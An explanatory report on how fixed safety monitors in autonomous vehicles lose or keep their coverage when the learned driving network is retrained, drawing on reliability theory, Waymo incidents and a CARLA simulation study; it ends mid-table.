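# How safety layers in autonomous vehicles cope when the learned driver is retrained

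## The learned driver, the safety layer and the cycle of retraining

An automated vehicle drives itself for part or all of a trip. In many such vehicles, neural networks do most of the driving, and this report calls them the learned driver. They turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. During training, a computer adjusts the networks' many numerical weights until their output matches examples of good driving or scores well in simulation.

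Nobody can check the learned driver's network line by line against a specification, so developers often pair it with a safety layer, a separate system that detects danger and can override it. A monitor in the safety layer assesses whether the current situation or the proposed action is dangerous, and decision logic determines which system controls the vehicle. The fallback is what the vehicle does once the safety layer takes over, such as braking hard or stopping at the roadside.

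Developers retrain the learned driver often and may leave the safety layer unchanged. Each retraining changes the mistakes the learned driver makes, and therefore what the safety layer has to correct.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

On 23 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty and the child was crossing midblock. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) adds that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement carried by CBS News that the car had detected the child and slowed from about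 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

Several steps take place between the child's first appearance and the car braking. In the design Waymo published in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information between networks but that people cannot read directly. Another network uses both to predict how other road users will move and to generate a path for the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks that path, and control software turns the accepted path into steering and brake pressure.

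The car keeps moving during all of this, covering 7.6 metres every second at 17 mph. Suppose that half a second passes before the brakes grip, and that the car then slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 13.4 metres from 25 mph. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Engineers call the set of states or actions from which a vehicle can still avoid a collision, under stated assumptions such as these, its safety envelope. The learned driver chooses the speed before anyone steps out, so it partly determines whether braking alone will be enough. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA is similarly asking whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

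A monitor can use information from almost any point in the chain, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving models, lists examples for most of these points. At the sensors, a monitor can test whether the camera image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network was trained on. It can read the network's activations, the intermediate values inside it, for signs that the network is failing to recognise the child. It can compare the proposed path with the child's predicted movement and hand control to the fallback if the two meet. Or it can work from the vehicle's state instead of the networks, checking the distance to the child and the closing speed against a fixed braking rule.

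Checks near the start of the chain can warn of a problem before a bad path exists, but their alarms are harder to interpret. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a safety engineer can learn very little about the whole system from a rule about neuron values. Traditional safety monitors avoid this problem by treating the monitored system as a black box and working out the state of the world from redundant observations.

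Once the monitor raises an alarm, the layer must act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that covers aircraft and other machines as well as cars, describes this action as a function. The function takes the vehicle's state, *x*, and the main controller's desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the command that the vehicle carries out, *u*<sub>act</sub>. If *u*<sub>des</sub> is safe, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer modifies it or substitutes a command from a backup controller. A safety layer that replaces an unsafe proposed action in this way at each time step is called a shield, or safety filter. Simpler designs respond only with emergency braking.

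### Modular and end-to-end driving

How much a monitor can read depends on how engineers built the learned driver. A modular system divides the task among components for perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. If the car fails to brake for the child, an engineer can check the object list to see whether perception missed her or planning failed to respond to her. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the design. However, errors propagate from one module to the next, and engineers tune each module separately rather than for the driving that results.

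An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that is trained as a whole and maps sensor data to driving actions. In the purest form, nothing readable exists between the camera image and the brake command. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a driver of this kind for their simulations in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They explain that the monitor can react only to hazardous actions, never to errors in the components that produced them. If the network has not registered the child, the monitor cannot detect that error directly and has to rely on its own sensors and the fact that the car is not braking.

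Many recent designs fall between these two. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep a recognisable internal structure but are trained as a whole. A safety layer may be able to use intermediate outputs even from a driver that was not designed for inspection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, passes obstacle detections and lane estimates from TransFuser++, an end-to-end research model, to a safety layer. Waymo trains its networks jointly but keeps the explicit object list, partly so that the car can check its own plans as it drives.

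Waymo has also argued publicly against the pure form. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" and calls the company's validation layer non-negotiable. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the head of its onboard software told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. Its validation layer is also "AI-based", although it checks plans against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. A safety layer with learned parts may itself need retraining, so it may not stay fixed while the driver changes.

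### What retraining changes

Driving does not change a network's weights. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning in robots, distinguishes execution from training. During execution, new observations change the next action but not the model. Training produces new weights, which then need validation before release.

At Waymo the cycle starts with software called the Critic, which flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company generates better alternatives for those moments and uses them as training data. It tests the retrained driver in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fixes worked, and releases it after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. Besides correcting mistakes, updates may handle new traffic signs and rules, close security holes, or improve performance and comfort, according to *Challenges of engineering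 safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020).

Retraining produces a new set of weights. When a programmer edits a braking rule, a reviewer can compare the old line with the new one. Comparing old and new weights is much less informative, because training changes a great many of them at once and no single weight represents "brake for children". The developer knows which data was used and can measure how the car performs on chosen tests, but has no list of the situations in which it will now behave differently.

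Test averages do not fill this gap, because gains in some situations can cancel losses in others. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

The rate can be well above zero while overall accuracy rises.

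In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted such flips in driving. They retrained two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenarios in turn, then tested the planners in 20-second simulated scenarios. A planner passed if it caused no collision, kept to the drivable area and the right direction, and made reasonable progress. In the main run, an update to PlanTF changed the verdict, on average, on 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group just trained. The overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, so most of the change would not have been visible from the pass rate alone.

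Diffusion Planner changed far less when the researchers mixed stored examples from earlier groups into the training. It passed 48 of 56 scenarios before the updates and 49 afterwards. It now passed two scenarios that it had failed before, and failed one that it had passed. The net gain of one scenario could easily be due to chance.

Some of the churn in PlanTF is also due to chance. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. But a safety layer has to deal with the new failures whether they come from the data or the seed. A better reason to be cautious about these results is that Li and colleagues simulated the updates with old recordings and tested planners that receive lists of objects, not raw sensor data. In their main experiments, no updating method measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving, so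 the churn in a company's successful releases could be smaller.

Open-loop testing, which is common and takes little compute, compares the planned path with the one a human driver took, without letting the plan affect what happens next. In 6 of 12 PlanTF runs, the retrained planner came closer to the human path than the original did, but in all 12 it scored worse than the original when it drove in simulation.

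When such faults occur on public roads, outsiders mostly learn which software versions were affected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reported that the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. By the time Waymo filed the report in December, all the affected cars had the corrected software. But on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's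 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The dates link the fault to software versions but do not establish that retraining caused it.

### How conventional practice treats change

According to Terrosi and colleagues, established safety engineering requires developers to change critical systems as little as possible and to document each change clearly enough for someone to verify it. Machine learning instead encourages frequent changes, with no record that could directly support verification.

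Car makers could once accept the older rule, because development of a conventional car was nearly finished when production ended. Marko and colleagues expect automated vehicles to need continuous improvement after sale, and warn that a fix can have side effects on functions that engineers have already proven. They therefore call for some form of recertification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured safety arguments, likewise puts retraining under change control. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), which argues for learned drivers, expects methods for quickly revalidating the driver as part of the wider system, but calls this an open question.

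### The case for a fixed safety layer

A safety layer seems to offer a way out, and the argument for it needs a few exact terms. A hazard is a situation that would end in a crash if the safety layer did nothing. Coverage is the share of hazards that the safety layer detects and resolves without a crash:

coverage = crashes that the safety layer prevents / crashes that would happen without it.

The safety layer can fail by not detecting the child, or by detecting her and braking too late. Both failures reduce coverage equally, as do collisions at 6 mph and 17 mph, because coverage does not measure severity. It also does not count false interventions, in which the layer overrides the learned driver when the driver would have coped. A car that brakes for every shadow could therefore have perfect coverage and still be useless as transport.

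Now let *h* be the number of hazards that the learned driver creates per kilometre, and *c* the coverage. Then

crash rate = *h* × (1 − *c*).

If the learned driver creates one hazard every 10,000 km and the safety layer resolves 99% of them, the vehicle crashes once every million kilometres. To show a crash rate that low directly, with 95% confidence, a developer would have to drive about 3 million km without a single crash. Testing the two factors separately is far cheaper. About 30,000 km without a hazard would support the figure for *h*, and about 300 simulated hazards, all resolved, would support the figure for *c*. (Each has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

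The saving grows with every update. An ideal safety layer is much simpler than the learned driver, so engineers can verify it thoroughly, once. They could then retrain the driver as often as they liked, each time measuring *h* again and multiplying it by the value of *c* from the earlier tests.

Hobbs and colleagues go further for layers whose output is provably safe, writing that the verification "does not need to be repeated when changes are made to the primary controller". In the terms used here, such a layer has a coverage of 1, so *h* drops out of the calculation. They add that the layer does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, and that the guarantee lapses when the real vehicle departs too far from the mathematical model it rests on. Terrosi and colleagues note that a real monitor's coverage is below 1, so for a car on the road the result still depends on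 *h*.

The argument fails if coverage depends on the learned driver, because *c* is then a property of the driver and the safety layer together. If retraining mainly removes hazards that the layer handled well, the layer will miss a larger share of those that remain, and the old value of *c* will make the retrained car look safer than it is.

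## Why coverage depends on the driver being monitored

Software engineers met this problem in programs without machine learning. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which one component, the primary, does the work and a simpler one, the checker, looks for errors in its output. Checkers are well regarded because verifying a result is often easier than producing it, and a checker that works differently from the primary seems unlikely to share its mistakes. Popov and Strigini object to measuring a checker's coverage once and then treating the figure as a property of the checker alone, not to using checkers.

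In a car, the learned driver is the primary and the safety layer is the checker. Coverage, as used here, includes both detecting errors and recovering from them. Popov and Strigini model only detection, but they note that much the same reasoning applies to recovery.

### Demands, outputs and missed errors

A demand, *x*, is all the values the primary works from at one moment, including any stored earlier. For a learned driver, that means the current sensor data plus whatever the network retains from the last few seconds. The demand profile, *Q*(*x*), gives the probability of meeting each demand in operation. A child stepping out between parked cars is more probable in a city taxi's profile than in a motorway lorry's.

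The primary responds to each demand *x* with an output *y*, which is either acceptable for that demand or wrong. Nobody knows in advance which errors a finished program will contain, so Popov and Strigini treat development as a random draw from all the programs that the process could have produced. *L*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a primary drawn in this way produces output *y* on demand *x*. The sum of *L* over all the wrong outputs is θ(*x*), the probability that the primary fails on *x*. This model suits retraining because a new random seed can by itself produce a network with different failures, and new training data changes the probabilities in the draw. For a particular trained network that always gives the same output on the same demand, *L* is 1 for that output and 0 for every other.

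The score function ω(*x*, *y*) describes the checker. It equals 1 if the output *y* is wrong for the input *x* and the checker misses the error, and 0 otherwise. Popov and Strigini illustrate this with a program that has to compute sin *x* to within 5%. Their checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1, the maximum value of sine, or if it exceeds *x* by more than a small margin. At *x* = 1.2 the correct answer is about 0.93. The checker catches an output of 1.3, so ω(1.2, 1.3) = 0, but misses an output of 0.5, so ω(1.2, 0.5) = 1.

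To find the probability of a missed failure, one adds up ω over all demands and outputs, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. Dividing by the total probability of failure gives the share that the checker misses, and the remainder is its coverage:

coverage = 1 − [ Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> ω(*x*, *y*) *L*(*x*, *y*) *Q*(*x*) ] / [ Σ<sub>x</sub> θ(*x*) *Q*(*x*) ].

Only ω describes the safety layer. *Q* comes from the roads and traffic, and *L* and θ come from the learned driver. If *L* or *Q* changes while ω stays fixed, coverage can in principle change to any value between 0 and 1. It would fall to 0 if the new driver failed only in ways the safety layer misses, and rise to 1 if it failed only in ways the layer catches. Popov and Strigini think these extremes are unlikely, but they consider an old coverage estimate useless in new conditions unless someone can argue how large the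 error might be.

### Fewer hazards, more crashes

A small invented example shows how far the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that a learned driver creates two kinds of hazard. In a frontal hazard it brakes too late for something ahead, and the safety layer prevents 95% of the resulting crashes. In a crossing hazard it pulls out in front of a vehicle coming from the side, and the safety layer prevents only 10%. The developer retrains the driver and leaves the safety layer alone. Per million kilometres, the results are:

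| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal hazards | 80 | 20 |
| Crossing hazards | 20 | 30 |
| All hazards | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes that the safety layer prevents | 78 | 22 |
| Crashes that still happen | 22 | 28 |
| Coverage | 78% | 44% |

Without the safety layer, version 2 is twice as safe as version 1. A developer who assumed that the 78% coverage measured with version 1 still held would predict 50 × 0.22 = 11 crashes. The car actually has 28, which is more than before the update.

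The safety layer performs exactly as well as before on each kind of hazard. Removing 60 frontal hazards reduced crashes by only 3, because the layer was already preventing most of the crashes those hazards would have caused. Adding 10 crossing hazards caused 9 more crashes. At these rates, one extra crossing hazard offsets the removal of 18 frontal ones.

Coverage can fall even as the car becomes safer. If version 2 had created 20 hazards of each kind, coverage would have dropped to 52.5%, but crashes would have fallen from 22 to 19. The old coverage figure would still have been badly misleading, because it would have implied about 9 crashes. With 50 hazards, version 2 has fewer crashes than version 1 only if its coverage is above 56%.

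Retraining the driver may first remove the hazards that the safety layer already handles well. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that debugging tends to find faults early if they cause frequent failures and to leave those that rarely cause any. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Retraining on a fleet's recorded mistakes may similarly fix the common ones first. If engineers designed the safety layer with the same common hazards in mind, the hazards that remain after retraining will increasingly be ones it handles badly. Terrosi and colleagues tested this idea in a driving simulation. After the driver improved, they observed lower coverage and, in some cases, a less safe car.

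### Averages over classes of demand

Developers usually divide driving into classes, such as day and night or town and motorway, and estimate coverage in each. Popov and Strigini show that averaging these estimates, weighted by how much driving falls into each class, gives the wrong overall coverage, even if every estimate is right and the driver has not changed.

Suppose a car does 90% of its driving by day and 10% at night. In every million kilometres, it meets 50 hazards by day and 50 at night. The safety layer resolves 90% of the daytime hazards and 50% of the night-time ones. Weighted by distance, its coverage is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which would mean 14 crashes. But there are 5 crashes by day and 25 at night, 30 in all, so the true coverage is 70%.

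The distance-weighted average gives night driving a weight of one tenth, although half of the hazards happen then. To express the error in general, let *C*(*x*) be the coverage on demand *x*, and let E stand for an average over the demand profile. Then

P(crash) = E[θ] × (1 − E[*C*]) − cov(θ, *C*).

The covariance, cov(θ, *C*), is positive if the learned driver fails most often where the safety layer works best, and negative if both have trouble in the same places. In the example it is −16 per million kilometres, and subtracting it from the predicted 14 crashes gives the actual 30. If the two coverage figures were swapped, the average weighted by distance would be 54%, which gives a prediction of 46 crashes, but the actual number would still be 30. Since nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, the simple average can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the number of crashes.

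Weighting each class by its hazards gives the correct coverage for the driver that produced those hazards, but retraining can change both the weights and the mix of hazards within a class. If the new driver brakes properly for pedestrians at night but still misses unlit trailers, the 50% coverage figure for night driving may no longer hold.

The same difficulty affects tests with artificial hazards. A developer who wants several hundred hazards in a short time has to create them, for example by corrupting the driver's inputs or outputs. Popov and Strigini discuss one case in which such fault injection gives trustworthy results, where a computer is exposed to stronger radiation to test its resistance to cosmic rays. If the radiation has the same composition and spatial distribution as in normal operation, faults become more frequent but their mix should stay the same. This argument fails if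 new faults arrive before the computer has finished dealing with the old ones. They see no comparable argument for design faults, because an injected fault may have nothing in common with the real ones. A learned driver's mistakes resemble design faults in this respect, since no physical law keeps their mix constant from one set of weights to the next.

### When an update is guaranteed to help

Popov and Strigini say that a change to the primary is guaranteed to improve the whole system if the new version succeeds on some demand where the old one failed and fails on no demand where the old one succeeded. They contrast this with a change that fixes a bug whose failures the checker caught but introduces another whose failures it misses. The retraining in the frontal and crossing example is the second kind of change if the ten extra crossing hazards arise on demands that version 1 handled correctly.

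The condition misses cases where the driver still fails on a demand but produces a different wrong output. Suppose the old driver fails on two demands and the safety layer catches both failures. Retraining fixes one of them. In the other, a van blocks the lane. The old driver headed straight for the van and the safety layer braked, but the new driver swerves around the van into a cyclist whom the monitor does not track. The update meets the condition because it fixed an old failure and added no new failing demand, yet the car now crashes on a demand where the safety layer used to prevent a crash.

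The sine program can go wrong in the same way. If an update changes its answer at *x* = 1.2 from 1.3 to 0.5, the program still fails on that demand, but the checker no longer detects the failure. The score function depends on both *x* and *y*, while the condition refers only to *x*. The condition works for a pair of independent shutdown systems, either of which can stop a reactor, because neither system's success depends on the other's output. For a monitor that judges the driver's output, the condition must also require the safety layer to do at least as well as before wherever the new driver still fails. Even then, the update may leave the crash rate unchanged, because the safety layer may already have caught every failure that the update fixes.

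Retraining usually seems unlikely to meet even the original condition. In the tests by Li and colleagues, PlanTF passed slightly less often outside the newly trained group, so more than half of the results that changed there were new failures. A developer can check for new errors only in the situations it tests, but the condition applies to every situation the car could face.

### The learned driver also changes the demands

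Popov and Strigini assume that the environment alone determines *Q*(*x*). Two primaries in the same environment therefore receive the same demands, although their different outputs give the checker different inputs. The assumption suits a reactor protection system, which responds when something in the plant goes wrong, but not a driver, whose decisions over the past few seconds help determine what happens next.

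In the earlier example, a child steps out 10 metres ahead of the car. If retraining teaches the driver to pass parked cars at 25 mph instead of 17, emergency braking can no longer prevent a collision, even if the driver and the safety layer both react to the child exactly as before. Coverage has fallen because *Q* has changed. Following other cars more closely or choosing another lane can have the same effect.

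Making each demand much larger can restore a fixed *Q*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini recommend something similar for systems that control a machine continuously, such as flight software, and treat a whole flight as a single demand. Treating each sensor reading as a separate demand would require modelling how failures on successive readings depend on each other, and two versions of the software would soon be working from different stored values. For a car, the large demand could be the conditions at the start of a trip, including the route, the weather and what other road users are about to do. The output *y* would then be the entire drive.

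The starting conditions no longer depend on the learned driver, so *Q* does not change when the driver's weights do. Coverage still depends on the driver, because *L*(*x*, *y*) now includes every choice of speed, lane and following distance the driver makes along the way.

### Different systems can still fail together

Terrosi and colleagues consider it good practice to give the monitor different sensors from the driver. Their monitor uses lidar, which their learned driver does not. Different software and a different development team may help further. Decades of research on duplicate software suggest that these differences do not make the two systems' failures statistically independent, and that the probability of both failing therefore can't be found by multiplying their failure probabilities.

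The best-known experiment was by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, it produced 27 separately developed versions of a program, each run on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems of three versions that decided the output by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some three-version systems were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

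The usual explanation for why programs fail together, from a model by Eckhardt and Lee, is that some demands are harder than others for all programs. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible demands, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. Across all five, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, around 110 times as many. When one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other program also fails about 64% of the time.

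A later model by Littlewood and Miller allows for versions built by deliberately different methods. Demands that are hard for one version may then be easy for the other, so the two can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues currently see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. In a car, heavy rain could easily degrade both a camera and a lidar, so using different sensors is not enough to justify the assumption.

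Independence is just one point on a scale that runs from no shared failures to complete overlap. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, therefore ask an assessor only how much they doubt that the two systems do at least as well as independence. If the two fail with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the smaller being *p*<sub>1</sub>, and the doubt is *d*, then before any joint testing

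P(both fail) ≤ (1 − *d*) *p*<sub>1</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> + *d* *p*<sub>1</sub>.

If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 1 in a million. With a 10% doubt about independence, the upper bound on that probability is about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 joint demands in which the two never failed together, the bound drops to about 1 in 48,000.

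This method was designed for a pair of systems that doesn't change. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini advise anyone who wants to be conservative to treat a program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since that fix. Under that rule, the 2,000 successful demands would no longer count after the driver's next retraining.

### A safety layer that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers the main solution to this problem. The work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary system, and either can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system had no faults, but such a claim was at least conceivable for the secondary system.

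Channel A is the complex system and channel B is the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. They use two different kinds of probability. The first, *p*<sub>A</sub>, is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The second, *p*<sub>B</sub>, is the probability that B is not perfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

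The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would always step in. Littlewood and Rushby then make a very pessimistic assumption: if B is imperfect at all, it fails every time A fails. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The multiplication is legitimate here because whether B has a flaw anywhere is a fact about B as a whole and does not vary with the demand. For known values of *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, a failure of A on one occasion therefore provides no information about whether B has a flaw. It does make B more likely to fail on the same demand, because that demand is probably a hard one.

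The bound also holds when A changes. Retraining may change which failures A has, but the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B misses all of them, and *p*<sub>B</sub> depends on how engineers designed and verified B. The developer can therefore measure the new *p*<sub>A</sub> and multiply it by the old *p*<sub>B</sub>, which was not possible with the coverage figure.

In practice an assessor does not know either value exactly. A failure of A in testing might suggest, for instance, that the developers of both channels misunderstood a safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, *C*<sub>0</sub>, for the probability of such common causes (they write it simply as *C*):

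P(system fails) ≤ *C*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *C*<sub>0</sub>) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where the capital letters stand for the assessor's estimates when there is no common cause. They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for *C*<sub>0</sub>, 1 in 1,000 for *P*<sub>A</sub> and 1 in 100 for *P*<sub>B</sub>. The bound is then about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. If an update made A ten times more reliable, the bound would fall only to about 1.1 in 100,000, because the common causes remain. If the update made A ten times less reliable, the bound would rise to about 11 in 100,000.

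A car's safety layer is closer to another design that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, in which A operates continuously and B monitors it. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

*M* + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *F*<sub>A</sub> is the failure rate of A and *M* the rate of failures from mechanisms that both channels share, such as sensors. Suppose that a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. With the 100 hazards per million kilometres of version 1, the product is 0.1 crashes. With the 50 hazards of version 2, it is 0.05. Leaving *M* aside, halving the hazards now halves the bound, whatever kinds of hazard remain.

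An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why *M* matters. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in others. A faulty control computer was generating the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not transmit them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but another computer was designed to discard its warning unless both control computers had failed. The aircraft's flawed test for computer failures did not show that both had failed, so the warning was discarded.

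### Why most driving monitors cannot make the claim

In the bound, *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, so a value of 1 in 1,000 means a 99.9% belief that the monitor misses no hazards at all. This is easy to confuse with 99.9% coverage, but a monitor with that coverage misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby would base the belief on a very simple design, formal proofs and failure-free testing. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and engineers then have to replace the channel.

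The safety layer with 78% coverage in the earlier example is known to fail in some cases, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound equals the hazard rate of the learned driver. This bound is correct, but it does not account for the crashes the safety layer prevents.

Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers, whose specification covers every error, from partial checkers, whose specification leaves some out. A monitor that checks only the lane ahead is partial. It may follow its specification exactly and still miss every vehicle that approaches from the side, so better programming would not necessarily help. A layer that brakes only in an emergency has a similar limit, because it does not slow the car before a child appears.

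One could claim more narrowly that the monitor always brakes when an object comes closer than a set distance, but a measured distance is only a sign of danger. Littlewood and Rushby insist that how well such a sign matches the real event is a matter of reliability, not perfection. In 1997, on American Airlines Flight 903, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working exactly as its designers specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

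In a car, whether the sign a monitor checks for matches the event it is meant to catch depends heavily on perception. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, some essential perception tasks can only be solved with machine learning, and traditional monitors often assume that the resulting picture of the world is correct. A proof that the braking rule is correct does not help if the network that supplies the distance fails to detect a child in the car's path.

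A safety layer can be almost certain to handle one kind of hazard and still leave the car exposed to others. Suppose a new layer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect on frontal hazards but ignores crossing hazards. For version 1, the bound is 80 × 0.001 + 20, or about 20 crashes per million kilometres. For version 2, the bound is about 30, even though that version creates half as many hazards.

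## A simulation in which a safer driver made a less safe car

The frontal and crossing example used invented numbers. Terrosi and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simulated car whose driver they trained in the ordinary way. They asked whether improving a learned driver can lower the coverage of an unchanged safety layer, whether the drop can be large enough to make the car crash more often, and what contributes to the drop. They had found no earlier study of these questions.

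### The simulated car

The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The driver was a single end-to-end network. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), trains two networks together. One chooses the driving commands, and the other estimates how much reward will follow, so that the algorithm can use those estimates to improve the first network's choices. DDPG suits driving because it can produce any steering angle within a range, while some other algorithms have to pick from a short list.

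The researchers saved the driver's weights at five stages of training, called C1 to C5. A higher number means more training but not always better driving, since C3 crashed more often than C2.

All five versions of the driver had the same safety layer, a lidar monitor and an emergency brake, neither of which used machine learning. The monitor compared two successive lidar scans to track objects and estimate how fast the car was approaching whatever was in front of it. If an object is 20 metres away in one scan and 19 metres away a tenth of a second later, the car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The monitor raised an alarm when the object was closer than the distance the car needed to stop.

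Each trip began at one of 150 places in the simulated city and ran through 15 others that the researchers picked at random. They set up every trip at four traffic levels. Normal traffic meant 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both. Using four random seeds for each combination of trip and traffic level gave 2,400 scenarios. Every version of the driver attempted all of them without the safety layer, and each run ended at the destination or at the first crash.

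### Replaying the same crash

Measuring coverage required finding out whether the safety layer would have prevented those particular crashes. Repeating the trip with the layer switched on would not have shown this, because a false alarm early on could slow the car. It might then reach a junction a few seconds late and never meet the vehicle it had hit the first time.

Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded every command the driver gave and replayed the trip exactly. The monitor ran throughout the replay and the researchers logged all its alarms, but they kept the emergency brake disabled until two seconds before the recorded crash. After that, an alarm made the car brake. If the car avoided the collision, they counted the crash as prevented and stopped the run.

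The two-second window was chosen to suit the car's top speed of 50 km/h, its reaction time and its braking distance. At 50 km/h the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, as in the Santa Monica example, it needs about 19 metres to stop, so the window is long enough for a stationary obstacle straight ahead.

The two runs are identical until the moment of braking, so any difference in outcome comes from the safety layer. A car that avoids a crash in the simulation does not drive on, so the experiment leaves out whatever would have happened afterwards, including any later hazards.

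### Five drivers, one safety layer

The table gives Terrosi and colleagues' measurements of the driver's crash rates alone, the safety layer's coverage, and the crash rates of the two together. The last two rows are averages over the four traffic levels.

| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
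| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km, with safety layer | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | Crashes per km, with safety layer | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
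| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km, with safety layer | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Both doubled | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km, with safety layer | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Average | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
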